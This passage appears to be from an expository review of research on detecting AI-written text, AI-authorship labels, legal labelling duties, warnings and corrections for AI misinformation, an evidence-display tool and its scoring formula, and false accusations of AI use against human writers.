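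Text that a person planned and an AI wrote or polished is harder to identify. On a smaller sample, the leading models identified its prose as AI-written 77% to 81% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much AI editing makes a text AI prose. The benchmark puts a text in that category even if the AI changed only 2% of the words. A platform that labels AI text would also have to decide how much AI editing requires a label.

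### What labels change

AI-authorship labels are meant to make readers more cautious. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated how accurate news headlines were or how willing they were to share them. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33.

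The AI label had about the same effect on true headlines as on false ones, and on human-written headlines as on AI-written ones. It therefore made readers slightly more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false. In the second experiment, the label had no detectable effect when the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or had drafted it from the journalist's sources. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the effect was about as large as with no explanation. The unexplained label probably made readers more sceptical because they assumed that "AI-generated" meant no person was involved.

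In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate short science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. A red AI label lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised those of false posts. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of machines as objective but cold.

A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certain readers would rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale. On either explanation, the label made it harder to tell true posts from false ones.

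These results seem to conflict with Gallegos and colleagues' finding that labels did not detectably change how far an AI-written message shifted support for a policy, even though 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. Part of the explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Readers of a headline have to decide whether something happened, and the source is one of their few clues, whereas readers of several reasons for a policy can judge the reasons even if they think less of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which learning that an AI had written some advice made people rate its source as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it.

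This can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked how accurate the message was and whether people would share it, and the labels had no detectable effect on those answers either. The size of the effect probably matters too, since they designed their experiment to detect a three-point difference in support and could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on headlines. Their label also described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have reassured people. Together, the studies suggest that a label can lower a text's credibility by a few points while having little or no effect on how persuasive it is.

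Even the credibility penalty may depend on the setting. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) found that people judged text labelled as AI-written or human-written to be mostly equally credible, with a slight penalty for AI only on social media posts. Any penalty falls on writers who disclose their use of AI, including those whose text is accurate. Someone running a network of invented journalists has no reason to add a label, so the platform would have to detect the text before labelling it.

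### What the law requires

China has required AI providers to mark the content they generate since September 2025. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports that the European Union's AI Act also requires labels, while two bills with similar aims introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass.

The European duty to disclose AI text, which was due to apply from August 2026, covers only text published to inform people about matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label once an editor has approved it. This exemption avoids penalising careful publishers, but it also means that readers can't assume that unlabelled text was written by a person.

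### Warnings and corrections

ChatGPT shows its users a standing notice that it can make mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested this notice and a fuller warning in two experiments with 1,223 Americans (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). Most participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics. Participants then rated their agreement with claims about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

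The notice, which only the first experiment included, affected neither rating. Before reading the article, people given the fuller warning learned that AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts. The warning lowered trust in AI in both experiments but did not detectably reduce the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had become suspicious of AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

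In the second experiment, some people also read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The estimated reduction from the warning was 0.25, which could be due to chance. Even so, the two estimates are too close to show that correcting works better than warning. People who got both the warning and the correction held about the same views as a control group that had read nothing misleading.

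The experiment measured agreement with an economic theory, and the correction contained arguments against that theory, so some of the correction's effect may have been ordinary persuasion. A reader could also stop believing in an invented professor and still favour tax cuts. Similarly, fact-checks of Trump's statements changed what people believed but not how they planned to vote.

A general warning is easy to display, but it also lowers trust in accurate answers, which matters more as errors become rarer. A correction does less of this harm but takes more work, some of which AI may be able to do. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Sun and Pan with 754 people. Participants were more willing to share a correction based on a fact-check than a simple rebuttal, whether a person or an AI had done the checking. However, this comparison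 measured willingness to share the correction, and people may share a correction without having believed the original claim.

### Showing readers the evidence

A website could show how well evidence supports a text, rather than who wrote it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* tests such a display, called Provenance Density. A panel beside the text shows the number of verified claims, such as five out of five, and names the sources.

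The 81 participants each read three short summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, while others were inventions in equally scholarly prose, such as a history of silk under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with an AI label and one with the evidence panel. These were the average ratings:

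| What appeared with the summary | False summaries | True summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The difference with no signal was one that chance alone would match or exceed 43% of the time (*p* = .43). With the panel, the difference was very large, at 1.82 standard deviations.

However, the researchers set the panel by hand to show strong evidence beside every true summary and none beside any false one, so it effectively gave readers the right answer. The experiment shows that people will use such a panel when it is always right.

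The ratings are also hard to compare because the summaries covered different topics. With no signal, the true summary was always about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha. Readers may have found quantum computing harder to believe. With the panel, the false summary was always about matcha. The paper argues that AI labels make readers discount accurate text, but true summaries scored higher with the label than without it. The difference in topics might also explain that result.

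A real panel would need software to calculate the score. The researchers built a version that splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and gives every result a weight:

> weight of a source = reputation × (share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the search result)³

Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia, government agencies and major news organisations, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for the rest. The software then combines the claims:

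> score = consistency × tanh(⅕ × sum over all claims of (total weight of the claim's sources)^1.2)

The function tanh turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. A language model answers the same question five times, and the software measures consistency as the share of the ten pairs of answers that don't contradict each other.

Suppose a text makes five claims, each with two reputable sources that contain all the right words, and eight of the ten claim-source pairs agree. The score is 0.8 × tanh(2^1.2), or 0.78. If the sources contain only half of those words, the score falls to 0.15.

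The formula checks whether a source mentions the same things as a claim, but not whether it supports the claim. A NASA page explaining that nobody can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon would count as full support for the claim that people can see it from there. The formula also adds up the evidence without dividing by the number of claims, so unsupported claims don't lower the score. A text with five well-supported claims and five invented ones would score the same as a text with only the five supported claims, provided the answers were equally consistent.

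The software performed poorly when the researchers tested it on 200 answers from a small version of GPT-4o, 41 of which were false. Its AUC for telling true answers from false ones was 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64), where guessing would give 0.5. The evidence part alone scored 0.470 and the consistency part alone scored 0.601. The consistency part can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Checking each answer took about 17 to 26 seconds.

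The large benefit in the experiment therefore depended on a signal that this software could not provide. Better software may be possible, since a current language model could read each source and judge whether it supports the claim. Until a display is reliable, it could do harm by giving false claims a mark of approval.

Ordinary source links carry a similar risk, because some participants in Kim and colleagues' study found answers more credible just for having them. The Debrief cites a 2025 Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis in which Grok 3, an older model, wrongly answered 94% of queries asking it to identify news articles. Users of the social network X still often ask Grok to check facts and treat its replies as authoritative.

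### Training readers and slowing them down

Training people to recognise AI text has had mixed results. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised people's accuracy with GPT-3 text only to about 55%. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, had more success in a study of 254 Czech speakers. Participants saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and decided which was human. Those told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't told.

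Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and were then right less than half the time. They were much more likely to be right when they found the human passage easier to read than the AI one, which suggests that they took ease of reading as a sign of a human author. This tendency was weaker among people who got feedback. Porter and Machery's poetry readers made a similar mistake.

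It is unclear why feedback worked here but not for Jakesch and colleagues. Comparing two passages side by side is probably easier than judging one profile, but readers outside an experiment seldom have a human version to compare. Attention is another limit. In Loth and colleagues' study, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but declined after about 30, as people increasingly called everything fake.

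This kind of training also teaches people to recognise AI text, which is a poor substitute for recognising errors. A reader who could spot every AI-written answer about drug doses would still not know which ones were wrong.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried several ways, such as having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's, or making them wait for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A company that trains or designs its chatbot to please users would have a reason to avoid these designs.

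### When good writing looks suspicious

As readers learn that AI writes polished prose, they may start to suspect people who write well. In May 2026, critics accused an entrant in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues report that the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, was mocked for investigating by asking Claude whether AI had written it. The writer was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the prize.

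Inexperienced readers often wrongly accuse people of using AI. Suppose 20 of a teacher's 100 students had AI write their essays. If she judges like the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study, she will accuse about 11 of those students and 41 of the 80 who wrote their own. Nearly four in five of her accusations will be false. If she judges like the experienced readers, she will accuse about 19 of the students who used AI and 3 who didn't. The inexperienced readers were suspicious of unusual words and a neutral tone, so students who write carefully and formally would be most at risk of a false accusation.

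Early AI detectors often flagged the work of people writing in a second language as AI-generated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Of these, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the detectors were more likely to classify them as human-written, which gave students who feared a false accusation a reason to use AI.

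*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that Liang's sample was small and that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. Desai and colleagues found very low error rates, which suggests that the best detectors have improved, but they did not report a separate rate for non-native writers.

Weaker detectors remain a problem. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. For seven of the 13, the change was large enough to matter in practice. Whether editing makes an honest author look guilty can therefore depend on which detector her university or publisher uses.

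Autistic people may be at risk too. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI text. If such mistakes are common, warning readers to distrust smooth or unusual prose would make the problem worse.
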